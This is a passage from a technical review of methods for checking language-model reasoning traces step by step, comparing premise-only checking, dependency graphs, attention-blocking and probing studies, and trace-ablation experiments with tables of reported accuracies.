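Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 69% with premise-only checking. This is the best-controlled evidence for the method, because the checker, the prompt format and the step-by-step procedure stayed the same. But most of the gain came from accepting valid chains that the checker had previously rejected. The share of flawed chains it rejected rose by only 6 points on average, and fell on two of the six tasks. Each percentage is based on 50 chains, so any one of them could easily be off by ten points.

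The worked example in the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of lines. Without the example, the checker that was given only the cited lines scored 53%.

Checking steps against their premises alone didn't help at all on Last Letters. Ling and colleagues attribute this to each step depending on all the previous ones, but the checker may have been unable to judge these steps. It couldn't tell valid chains from flawed ones with either prompt. With the worked example it accepted nearly every chain, valid or not, and without it, it rejected 88% of the valid chains and 80% of the flawed ones.

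Better checking didn't produce better answers either. Ling and colleagues had the model write ten chains for each problem, discarded any chain with a rejected step, and took a vote among the rest. Accuracy was slightly lower than with a vote among all ten, falling from 92.98% to 92.60% on Last Letters, for example. This is partly because some discarded chains had a right answer despite a flawed step, like the rainfall solution with the missing citation. False alarms also add up over a chain. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, a valid chain of seven steps passes only about 70% of the time.

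### Checking steps and then following the graph

Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to extend premise-only checking to ordinary chains and to separate new mistakes from inherited ones. Their algorithm has four stages:

1. A model lists the premises of each step.
2. The model sees each step on its own and looks for calculation errors.
3. The model sees the step with its premises and decides whether it is logically consistent with them.
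4. A program goes through the dependency graph. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

In the pens trace, every calculation is right, so stage 2 finds no errors. Stage 3 should catch s2, because it assumes that 8 pens are taken from each box, which isn't in the question. Step s3 passes both checks, but stage 4 then marks it as an accumulation error because s2 is one of its premises.

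If the model lists s2 as a premise of s4, the program wrongly marks s4, which is a correction, as an accumulation error too. The fourth stage therefore needs each link to mean that a step relies on an earlier one, not merely that it responds to it.

For comparison, the same models received the question and all the steps so far, and labelled the next step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical error or an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues merged mathematical and logical errors when scoring, because models often confused them. The reference labels came from o1-preview, and in a hand check 5 of 71 samples had a problem with the error labels.

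The checkers were all models from 2024. Their average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Checker | GSM8K, all steps | GSM8K, premises | MATH, all steps | MATH, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 | 69.7 | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 72.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
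| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

Chains with planted errors were generally easier to check than chains in which the model had made its own mistakes. With all steps visible, for example, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 77.0% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains with planted errors, but only 58.4% in chains with natural errors. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors may make checkers look better than they are.

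### Where the gain comes from

For naturally wrong GSM8K chains, Mukherjee and colleagues also give the accuracy for each type of step:

| Type of step | Llama 70B, all steps | Llama 70B, premises | GPT-4o, all steps | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| New error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The largest change by far is in accumulation errors. The reported averages for these chains fit a mix of about 34% correct steps, 36% new errors and 30% accumulation errors. With that mix, Llama gains about 14 points from accumulation errors and 5 from new errors but loses 3 on correct steps, for a net gain of 16. GPT-4o's 11-point gain divides similarly.

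But in the premise-based method, a program identifies accumulation errors from the dependency graph, so the model never judges them. When the model could see all the steps, it had to identify these errors itself from a definition in the prompt. A model could also look for new errors with the whole chain visible, and a program could then trace their consequences. The large gain is therefore better evidence for using a dependency graph than for hiding the rest of the chain.

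The gain is smaller for new errors alone, and part of it comes from flagging more steps. Flagging more steps indiscriminately doesn't raise the average of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on new errors. By that measure, Llama improves from 78.8% to 82.0% and GPT-4o from 72.0% to 74.6%.

Even this smaller gain may not come entirely from the shorter context, because Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt and the number of questions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models detected 31% of omitted premises in chains of reasoning with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. *NCV* (2025) reports that checking a long chain is also more effective when the check is split into many small yes-or-no questions.

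The averages also depend on how many chains are wrong, which is about two-thirds in PERL. On MATH chains with a right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% when it checked steps against their premises alone, while on naturally wrong chains it rose from 55.6% to 70.9%. In a mix of these two kinds of chain, premise-only checking labels more steps correctly only if at least 54% of the chains are wrong. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 26%. Using such a checker on a model that usually gets the answer right could therefore produce more wrong labels, though this may be acceptable if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

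### Missing and extra premises

Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH when it checked each step against its premises alone. Almost all of the loss came from chains with a right answer, where its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. It had found 82% of the listed premises on this dataset. If its misses were independent, it would find both premises of a two-premise step about 68% of the time.

A missing premise can make a correct step look wrong. If the checker sees s5 without s1, a strong model can still work out the 60, but a weaker one may label s5 unsupported. The program then marks s6, s7 and s8 as accumulation errors, so one missing premise produces four wrong labels.

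An extra premise is usually less harmful, but it can still make stage 4 mislabel a step. If the model wrongly listed s2 as a premise of s5, the program would mark s5 as an accumulation error even though s5 never uses the 40.

Missing premises probably don't fully explain Llama 3.1 8B's results. Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% of the premises on MATH, yet its average accuracy rose by almost 10 points. Its accuracy on chains with a right answer fell from 98.1% to 82.7%, a much smaller drop than Llama's. Llama 3.1 8B may also have been worse at judging a step from an excerpt. Giving it o1-preview's premises would have separated the two explanations, but Mukherjee and colleagues report that test only for three larger models. Those models already found most premises themselves, and using o1-preview's premises changed their accuracy by less than 4 points.

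### Long traces

The case for hiding text seems stronger in long traces, where there is far more to hide. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the steps in their AIME and GPQA traces, they showed it the steps within two arrows of the one being judged, meaning its sources and their sources. At an average in-degree of 1.3 to 2.0, that is about three to six steps. For s6 in the pens trace, the judge would see the question, s5 and s1.

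They chose this partly because showing every earlier step wasn't practical. In a trace of 456 steps, checking each step against all the earlier ones means processing about 104,000 steps, compared with under 3,000 at six steps per check. These totals leave out the work of finding each step's premises, which usually means giving a model the whole trace up to that point. That takes as much processing as the full check would have. Checking against premises alone does save processing if someone reuses the graph for several checks, or if the model cites its premises as it writes, as in Natural Program.

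Lee and colleagues then looked at 153 steps, from 50 traces, that the judge had flagged as errors. They considered 94 clear errors, 29 partly errors and 30 not errors. That means 80.4% of the flags were justified if the partial errors are counted, and 61.4% if they aren't. This measures precision but not recall, because they didn't look for errors among the steps the judge had passed. They also didn't run the same judge with more of the trace visible, so these percentages don't show whether the short excerpt helped.

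Lee and colleagues decided against using a *process reward model*, a model trained to score reasoning steps, because the leading ones had not been trained on long traces. Between 24% and 51% of the steps these models flagged as errors were plans or comments, which can't be right or wrong in the relevant sense. Some of the models can also process only 4,096 tokens at a time.

Accumulation errors were also common in long traces. Of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces that the model later commented on negatively, the judge labelled 17.1% as new errors and 33.8% as accumulation errors. But when GPT-5.1 annotated the same traces, those figures became 22.4% and 16.3%, so whether a step counts as an accumulation error depends heavily on which annotator produced the dependency graph.

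### Premises, web search and a logic solver

Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate checker in their ReasonDiag tool. It links each checkable claim to its premises, then searches the web for evidence and flags the claim if it finds no sources or if the sources conflict. It also translates the claim and its premises into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

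They write that even a small unstated assumption makes a step fail the logic test. But as they describe the test, some unsupported steps would pass. For example, "x is greater than 5" doesn't follow from "x is greater than 3", but it would pass because both can be true. The model that translates each step into formulas also sees the whole trace up to that step, so the translation isn't strictly premise-only.

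To evaluate the tool, annotators labelled the errors in 13 long traces from DeltaBench, a benchmark for finding mistakes in long reasoning. The traces contained 1,171 checkable sentences. GPT-5 was the underlying model for ReasonDiag and for two simpler methods, which only prompted it to look for errors. The results, averaged over the traces, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
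| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Yes-or-no prompt for each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| Adapted DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag found more of the errors than the yes-or-no prompt, but more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong, and its F1 was lower. Its recall was higher in seven of the 13 traces, equal in three and lower in three. Chen and colleagues designed it to favour recall, reasoning that dismissing a false alarm takes a reader less time than searching a long trace for a missed error.

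Across all the traces, 44.48% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from following the graph from a flagged step to the steps that depended on it. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The web search found a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and ReasonDiag counted it as a refutation, then flagged a run of 18 steps that could be traced back to that one sentence. Without the propagated false alarms, ReasonDiag's precision would be roughly 0.44, about the same as the yes-or-no prompt's, although removing propagated flags would probably also miss some real errors.

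Runs of false alarms are easier to handle than scattered ones, since a reader who clears the first step can dismiss the rest. ReasonDiag helps by drawing the links between flagged steps. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They all used the tool, so the ratings don't show how well they would have found wrong steps in the plain text.

### Stronger checkers

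Among the 2024 models, the stronger checkers gained more from seeing only a step's premises. On GSM8K, Llama 8B gained 6 points and Llama 70B gained 11, while GPT-4o gained twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. But even the large models missed most accumulation errors when they saw the whole chain, so they had plenty of room to improve. A newer model that can ignore irrelevant steps on its own may gain much less.

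Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a higher F1 with a simple prompt than with premises and a solver, so the advantage of checking a step against its premises alone may not persist with strong checkers. But ReasonDiag also used web search and logical translation, which could have caused the extra false alarms even if showing GPT-5 only the premises would have helped. It is therefore still unclear whether a strong checker finds more errors when it sees less of the trace. A direct test would ask the same model the same question about each step, once with the whole trace and once with only the premises, and compare both sets of answers with existing human labels.

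Some errors might be harder to find from the premises alone, however strong the checker is. In one problem that Ling and colleagues describe, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. GPT-3.5-turbo took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, so it converted the quarters and started from 267. The checker didn't catch this. The step cited only the line about the 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and its arithmetic was right. The uncited lines about her parents giving her pennies make it clearer that the question is about coins.

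Later steps can also reveal a mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step a checker rejects may not be where the error began. In one trace from ReasonDiag's user study, the model borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction but failed to reduce it, and later calculated that a single digit was equal to 10. A checker that sees the whole trace can use that impossible digit as a clue to the earlier mistake. A premise-only checker doesn't see it when judging the subtraction, but if it rejects the later step, a reader can follow the arrows back from there. A mathematics student using ReasonDiag found the mistake this way, starting from the final answer and following the flagged steps back through the 97-step trace.

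## Does the model's own computation rely on the same few steps?

An in-degree of one or two means that a reader needs only one or two earlier steps to check a step. The model may have used more of the trace, less of it, or different parts when it wrote that step. Finding out requires experiments on the model, and Bogdan and colleagues tried three methods. They had the model rewrite a trace from a given sentence onwards, recorded which sentences its attention concentrated on, and blocked its attention to one sentence at a time.

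Most of their results come from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Their 20 traces cover ten competition problems that this model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each problem, one trace reaches the right answer and one reaches a wrong answer. They repeated the rewriting experiment and the attention measurements on an 8-billion-parameter model and found broadly similar patterns, but they didn't repeat the blocking experiment.

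### Measuring a change in predictions

Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If someone interferes with the model, these probabilities shift. The usual measure of the shift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P$ is the model's normal set of probabilities, $Q$ is the set after the interference, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is 0 if the probabilities don't change. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

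Suppose the model is about to write the answer in the pens trace, and gives 13 a probability of 90% and everything else 10%. Someone then blocks an earlier step, and the probability of 13 falls to 50%. Treating "13" and "anything else" as the only two outcomes, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Other shifts from the same starting point give these values:

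| Probability of 13 after blocking | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 85% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 15% | 1.40 |

The divergence measures how much blocking a step changes the model's prediction, not whether the prediction gets worse. If blocking a step raised the probability of the right answer, 13, from 50% to 90%, the divergence would be 0.51 nats even though the prediction would have improved.

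### Rewriting the trace from one sentence on

The first method, *resampling*, picked out sentence 13 in the problem about binary digits. A sentence's score is the divergence between the final answers when the model keeps it and when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning. A replacement counts as different if its automatically measured similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in the data, so about half of all replacements qualify. If fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements for a sentence qualify, its score becomes unreliable.

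Sentences in which the model plans, expresses doubt or backtracks had the largest effects on the answer, while calculations and recalled facts had smaller ones. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that earlier sentences often determine which calculations the model will do. When the model had to replace a calculation, it tended to write nearly the same one.

The score for a pair of sentences is how much keeping the earlier one raises the probability that the later one, or something close to it, appears. In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. A sentence further on expresses doubt about whether the count fully included pages 440 to 449. Four earlier sentences each raised the probability of that doubt, but only by 0.06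 to 0.12.

Effects can also be negative. Adding up the 4s to get 187 made the model less likely, by 0.22, to go back and check the hundreds place. A premise set can't represent this effect, since a step can't have as a premise something that made it less likely.

Replacing a sentence can change everything the model writes afterwards, so the score includes indirect effects as well as direct ones. In graph terms, it is closer to a test for any path from one step to another than a test for a direct arrow. A sentence with a high score may therefore support a later step indirectly rather than be one of its premises.

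### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

A transformer has many attention *heads*, each of which weights the earlier text differently. The 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that every sentence received from later ones, leaving out the nearest few. This attention was spread fairly evenly in most heads, but in some, a handful of sentences received far more than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with this uneven pattern *receiver heads*.

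Heads that concentrated their attention strongly in one half of the problems tended to do so in the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random. These 16 heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations.

High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model used it, so Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off and measured accuracy on 32 problems. The model answered 64% correctly with all heads working, 28% without 512 of its receiver heads, and 37% without 512 other heads, mostly matched by layer. When they switched off only 256 heads, accuracy was 49% without receiver heads and 53% without the others, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads thus seem to matter more than other heads, but the researchers could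 detect the difference only after switching off over a quarter of the model's heads.

This kind of concentration doesn't imply a low in-degree. If every later sentence attends to the same eight planning sentences, only a few sentences in the trace are important, but each later sentence still has an in-degree of eight.

A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. The attention weights at each token sum to one, so as a trace grows, the same total is split among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But tokens attend more to recent text, and every token that follows a late sentence is close to it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these two effects should cancel out. Their exploratory checks didn't suggest that position explained their findings, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences.

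### Blocking attention to one sentence

The third method comes closest to testing individual arrows. The model processes the same trace twice, once normally and once with all attention to a chosen sentence blocked in every layer and head. Bogdan and colleagues then compare the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of each later sentence in the two runs. Keeping the text fixed is meant to isolate direct effects, since it excludes any effect that works by changing the wording of the sentences in between.

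In the pens trace, blocking s5 should make the 52 in s6 ("Each person gets 52 / 4 = 13") much harder to predict. It should hardly change the prediction of "person", which the model can predict from "Each" and the question. The score for the pair combines the effects on all of these tokens.

Studies combine the tokens' divergences in different ways. Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithm of each token's divergence, not the divergence itself. For two tokens with divergences of 1 and 0.0001 nats, the plain average is about 0.5, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01. Their method therefore gives less weight to one strongly affected number in a sentence of ordinary words, and its scores can't be compared with plain averages.

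Bogdan and colleagues compared the blocking scores with the resampling scores. The two rankings of sentence pairs agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, but the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The average rose to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart, where direct effects should be a larger share of the total. They consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, the two causal methods often disagree about which pairs matter, so there was no guarantee that either would match the textual arrows.

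In the binary-digits trace, blocking identified some links that a reader would recognise. Sentence 12, where the model decides to double-check its answer of 20, strongly affects sentence 43, where the other calculation gives 19, and sentence 66, where the model attributes the difference to leading zeros. Sentence 32, which gives the decimal value 419,430, affects sentence 46, where the model decides to recheck that value, and sentence 59, where it confirms it. The link from 12 to 66 spans 54 sentences, so blocking can detect dependence on distant steps. But this is one trace, and Bogdan and colleagues interpreted it themselves.

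They acknowledge that blocking creates a situation the model wasn't trained on, where a sentence is still in the text but the model can't attend to it. A large shift in the model's predictions could therefore come from the unusual input rather than from dependence on the blocked sentence. They also note that their methods don't fully handle *overdetermined* sentences, which have several independent causes, each sufficient alone. If the model could get the 60 in s5 either from s1 or by redoing the multiplication from the question, blocking s1 may change little even if the model normally takes the 60 from s1.

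### Why the number depends on a threshold

An annotator either draws an arrow between two steps or doesn't, whereas blocking gives every pair a score, which is almost never exactly zero. If every nonzero score counts as a dependency, a step depends on nearly every step before it. To get a smaller number, researchers have to choose a threshold below which an effect doesn't count.

Suppose, as an invented example, that blocking s1, s2, s3 and s4 in turn shifted the model's predictions for s5 by 0.5, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3 nats. The number of steps s5 depends on would vary with the threshold, and the scores don't determine which threshold is right. With a threshold of 0.4, s5 depends on one earlier step, with 0.1 on two, and with 0.01 on all four.

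Measurements in Dalton (2026), *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, show how much this matters. The model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, added numbers with up to six digits. Its developers have released versions from successive stages of its training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second trains it on preferences between answers, and the last uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

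For the blocking experiment, Dalton used 202 written solutions to 101 problems with four or six digits. Each solution is divided into headings, bullet points, sentences and short phrases, about 28 units on average. Dalton blocked each unit in turn and averaged the plain divergence over the tokens of every later unit:

| Training stage | Effect on the next unit, in nats | Effect 11 or more units later | Distant pairs at or above 0.01 nats |
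|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.751 | 0.011 | 17.3% |
| Preferences | 1.315 | 0.019 | 24.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.424 | 0.022 | 26.1% |

In the two-outcome example, a divergence of 1.4 nats corresponds to a probability falling from 90% to 15%, and a divergence of 0.01 to one falling from 90% to 85%. Later training made the model more sensitive to its written steps at all distances, but at every stage the effect on the next unit was about 65 to 70 times as large as the effect on distant ones.

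At a threshold of 0.01 nats, dependence isn't sparse in these solutions. More than 91% of neighbouring pairs reach this threshold, as do about a quarter of distant pairs in the fully trained model. If the share falls steadily with distance, the last unit in a 28-unit solution would depend on between 8 and 14 of the 27 before it. At a threshold of 0.5 nats, it would probably depend on few units besides the nearest. The in-degree could therefore be about one or about ten, depending on the threshold.

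Addition may also exaggerate how sharply the effect drops with distance. In column addition, each column needs a carry only from the column to its right, so a written solution rarely needs to refer far back. The large effect on the next unit is what we would expect from a textual graph of addition, and a task whose steps rely on more distant premises might show a slower decline.

A large divergence also didn't mean that the answer became less likely. Blocking a unit in the last fifth of a solution changed the fully trained model's predictions for the answer tokens by 0.489 nats on average, compared with at most 0.107 for earlier units. Yet the probability of the actual answer tokens rose slightly on average.

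### Comparing the scores with the arrows

Lee and colleagues tested whether blocking attention identifies the same links as reading the text. They computed blocking scores for QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems and used them to predict the arrows in their annotated graphs. They plotted precision against recall across all thresholds instead of choosing one. With a strict threshold, the scores predict few arrows, most of them ideally correct, and loosening it finds more of the real arrows but adds many false ones.

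The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a much simpler method that doesn't use the model and links each step to the nearest one or more steps before it.

The pens trace shows why this simple method is hard to beat. Without the question, the trace has 8 arrows among 28 possible pairs, so random guesses would be right 29% of the time. Linking each step to the one before it gives 7 arrows, of which 3 are right (s2 → s3, s5 → s6 and s6 → s7). Linking each step to the two before it gives 13 arrows, of which 6 are right, so this rule has a precision of 46% and a recall of 75% without using the content of the steps. It misses only s1 → s5 and s1 → s7.

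A causal score that only fell with distance would do about as well as this rule. To do better, a score would have to identify the distant steps that matter and exclude the nearby ones that don't. The blocking scores on QwQ's traces seem to do little of either.

### What could explain the mismatch

Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores predict the arrows mainly because of distance. Dalton's measurements fit this, since a drop by a factor of 65 or more could easily hide the difference between a distant step that matters and one that doesn't. Nearby text also affects predictions of things unrelated to premises, such as the notation and layout of the next line. The score counts every token of a sentence, so it includes these effects as well as effects on the numbers.

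The test may also have favored the nearest-step rule over the blocking scores. Some steps contain wording that is easily disturbed, so blocking almost any earlier step shifts the model's predictions for them. If Lee and colleagues applied each threshold to all pairs at once, as is usual for this kind of curve, they would have selected too many sources for those steps and too few for others. The nearest-step rule selects the same number of sources for every step with enough steps before it, which suits graphs where in-degree varies little. Ranking the sources separately for each step would make the comparison fairer.

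Alternatively, the scores may be right and the graphs may leave out steps that the model uses. Lee and colleagues checked 30 unlinked pairs with very high scores by hand and found that seven lacked a link because of annotation errors. In the other 23, the model's predictions changed a great deal although a reader found no connection. The later step in those pairs may depend on the earlier one in a way that isn't visible in the text, but the scores could also be high simply because the two steps are close together.

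Bogdan and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can depend on something a reader doesn't need, because resampling leaves the model with ordinary text. Sentence 13 changed the answer without being a premise of it. But Lee and colleagues' graphs include arrows from plans, so they should already capture many such effects. The graphs would miss effects like the one in the page-number example, where several sentences each make a later doubt slightly more likely.

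Both methods may also work correctly but measure different things. A premise set lists what is sufficient to check a step, while blocking tests whether the model depends on one particular sentence. If two sentences contain the same information, blocking either one alone may have little effect.

Dalton found a case like this. In a separate experiment, each version of the model continued from the same partly written solution while Dalton blocked its attention to a chosen unit throughout. Blocking a unit that applies a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the relevant digit of the answer hardly more often than blocking a random unit. Dalton suspected that the model could recover the carry from the unit before, which often states it too, and therefore blocked both. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

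| Training stage | Nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Both carry units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| Preferences | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

Testing one unit at a time would have suggested that the written carry didn't matter. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from 28 problems, although Dalton describes a sample of 51. In that case, the last two columns for the fully trained model would represent 22 and 15 correct answers. Blocking both carry units also changed other digits of the answer and sometimes kept the model from finishing the solution, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop.

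Distance has the most direct support as an explanation of the result on QwQ's traces, but correcting for it probably wouldn't make the scores and arrows agree completely, because the carry experiment shows that blocking single steps can miss a dependence even between neighbours. Researchers could correct for distance by comparing only pairs of steps that are equally far apart. For example, if the model uses the steps that a reader would, then among pairs exactly ten steps apart, those with an arrow should have higher scores than those without. Blocking two or more steps at once would help with redundancy, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

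### Looking for the graph inside the model

Researchers can also look for a dependency graph in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *LLMs Think with DAGs* does this with *probes*, small predictors trained to read a given property from the hidden states. If a very simple probe succeeds, the hidden states must contain that information in an accessible form.

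The main test used ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles that come with facts, rules and a proof. A puzzle might include the fact that Anne is kind and the rule that kind people are smart, which are the two premises of "Anne is smart". Qwen3-14B read the facts and rules, followed by only one statement from the proof. One probe used the hidden states for that statement to estimate how far along the proof it was. A second probe took a pair of statements and estimated how many steps apart they were, and a third estimated whether one was a premise of the other.

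All three probes worked best in the middle layers, around layer 25. They did much better there than controls that used the statement without the facts and rules, simple word counts, or scrambled labels. The model's states therefore reflect something about the structure of the proof before the model has written any reasoning. The probes could read arrows between statements at similar levels of the proof in earlier layers than arrows that skip several levels.

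Lee and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their result, on the grounds that greater distance makes dependence harder to detect. But distance in this work is the number of levels between two statements in the proof, not the amount of text between two steps of a trace. The arrows between distant statements also became readable in deeper layers. The work is therefore weak support for the claim that distance in a long trace hides the dependence between its steps.

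The probes also don't provide a step's causal in-degree, the number of earlier steps the model uses to produce it. They recover the graph of the puzzle's published proof, not of the steps the model wrote. To rebuild that graph, the researchers first gave every statement except the conclusion its best outgoing arrow, then added others that passed two thresholds. They tuned those thresholds to reproduce known proofs as closely as possible, so the number of arrows in the rebuilt graph depends on the proofs they chose.

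*LLMs Think with DAGs* offers some evidence that the structure affects what the model writes. As the model wrote more of a solution, the proof's graph became easier to read from the hidden states if the solution ended in the right answer, but stayed about equally hard to read if it ended in a wrong one.

The researchers then changed the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They took 121 puzzles it had answered wrongly, kept the first 384 tokens of each solution, and slightly shifted the hidden states so that the probes would read the correct graph more clearly. Over three attempts at each puzzle, the number of right answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363. With two further shifts later in the solution, it rose to 73. On puzzles the model had originally answered correctly, the number stayed almost the same, at 332 without any shift and between 331 and 336 with shifts.

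Most wrong answers remained wrong, and the gain has more than one possible explanation. The researchers calculated each shift from the correct proof, so it could have given the model information about the solution as well as a clearer structure. The main comparison was with no shift. Testing a random shift of the same size would show whether the direction mattered or whether any small disturbance helps a model recover from a failed attempt.

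Dalton ran that control for carries in addition. Probes applied at the end of the question, before any reasoning, were about 71% to 74% accurate at identifying whether a column would receive a carry, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then shifted the hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite carry. These shifts moved the model towards the answer with the opposite carry no more than random shifts of the same size did. Copying in hidden states from a problem with the opposite carry also did not produce the expected answer in any of 64 test pairs.

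The model may still use carries despite these failures, since the information could be spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed. But the failures show that a probe can read a quantity from the hidden states without finding the part of the computation that controls the answer. The same caution applies to an arrow that a probe recovers from a proof, even when the probe is accurate.

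## Does the answer survive when the other steps are removed?

If a conclusion depends on just a few steps, the model should still reach it when given only those steps. In the pens trace, s1, s5 and s6 support s8. Someone could delete the rest, including s8 itself, and see whether the model still answers 13. But s6 ends with 13, so the model could pass by copying it.

Most experiments that remove text from a trace have some version of this problem. They go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which truncated chains of about four sentences after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by how much the answer's log-probability drops when that step and everything after it are removed. A cut like this tests a whole stretch of text at once. If the pens trace stops after s6 and the model still answers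 13, it didn't need s7 or s8. But if cutting from s5 onwards caused a large drop, that wouldn't show which of the missing steps mattered.

### Traces without words

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, removed text from throughout the trace. Three open models, OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote traces for AIME 2025 (30 problems, ten traces each), GPQA and CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems. The researchers altered each trace and gave it back to the model that wrote it, followed by an opening such as "Thus, the answer is", so that the model had to answer immediately. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the AIME problems when given this opening, but 46% without it, because it could then reason from scratch.

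Shuffling the lines made almost no difference on AIME. OLMo stayed at 78.0%, GPT-OSS went from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek rose by a point. On CodeElo the three models lost 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points, and OLMo also lost 2.5 on GPQA. These results contradict the paper's own claim that every model lost less than half a point on all three tasks. Order probably matters more for programming tasks because the traces contain drafts of code.

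The deletion experiments cover only GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. "Masked" means that a black square replaces the characters, and "deleted" means that they are gone. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Change to the trace | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| Letters deleted | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Answer masked | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Letters and answer masked | 68.1 | 51.8 |
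| Letters and answer deleted | 58.7 | 46.7 |
| All digits masked | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting every letter lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while masking the letters raised it by 4.7 points. That gain is about 14 of 300 answers, which covered only 30 problems, so it may be partly chance. With the letters deleted and the lines shuffled, the model still gave the right answer 83% of the time.

These results don't show that a few steps are enough, because the experiment removes words but keeps every step. Deleting the letters from the pens trace leaves every calculation ("60 − 8 = 52" and "52 / 4 = 13"). A reader could work out most of the dependencies between steps by matching the numbers, whatever order the lines are in.

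### Copying the answer

The lower rows of the table show the controls for copying the stated answer. Masking the answer wherever it appeared lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 73.3%, so the model often relied on the stated answer but could usually answer correctly without it. With no trace, accuracy was 4%, which suggests that the model was using the rest of the trace when the answer was masked.

The model may have had very little work left to do when the answer was masked. One of the problems asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A trace with every 70 masked could still contain "21 + 49", and the model would only have to add the two numbers. The only control that hides these late results along with the answer is masking all the digits, which also hides every other number in the trace.

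The controls also weaken the claim that order is unimportant. Shuffling the lines lowered the score by 0.4 points when the trace was otherwise intact, but by 16 when the letters and the answer were masked. Removing the question lowered it by 2 points when the trace was intact and by 49 under the same masking. The words, line order and question each seem dispensable when the answer is visible, and they can partly substitute for one another when it is masked.

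Chen, Liao and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy on the otherwise unaltered traces stayed at 91.3%, so the model wasn't simply choosing the most frequent candidate. It could still have copied the true answer from the trace and passed over 123 because nothing in the trace leads to it.

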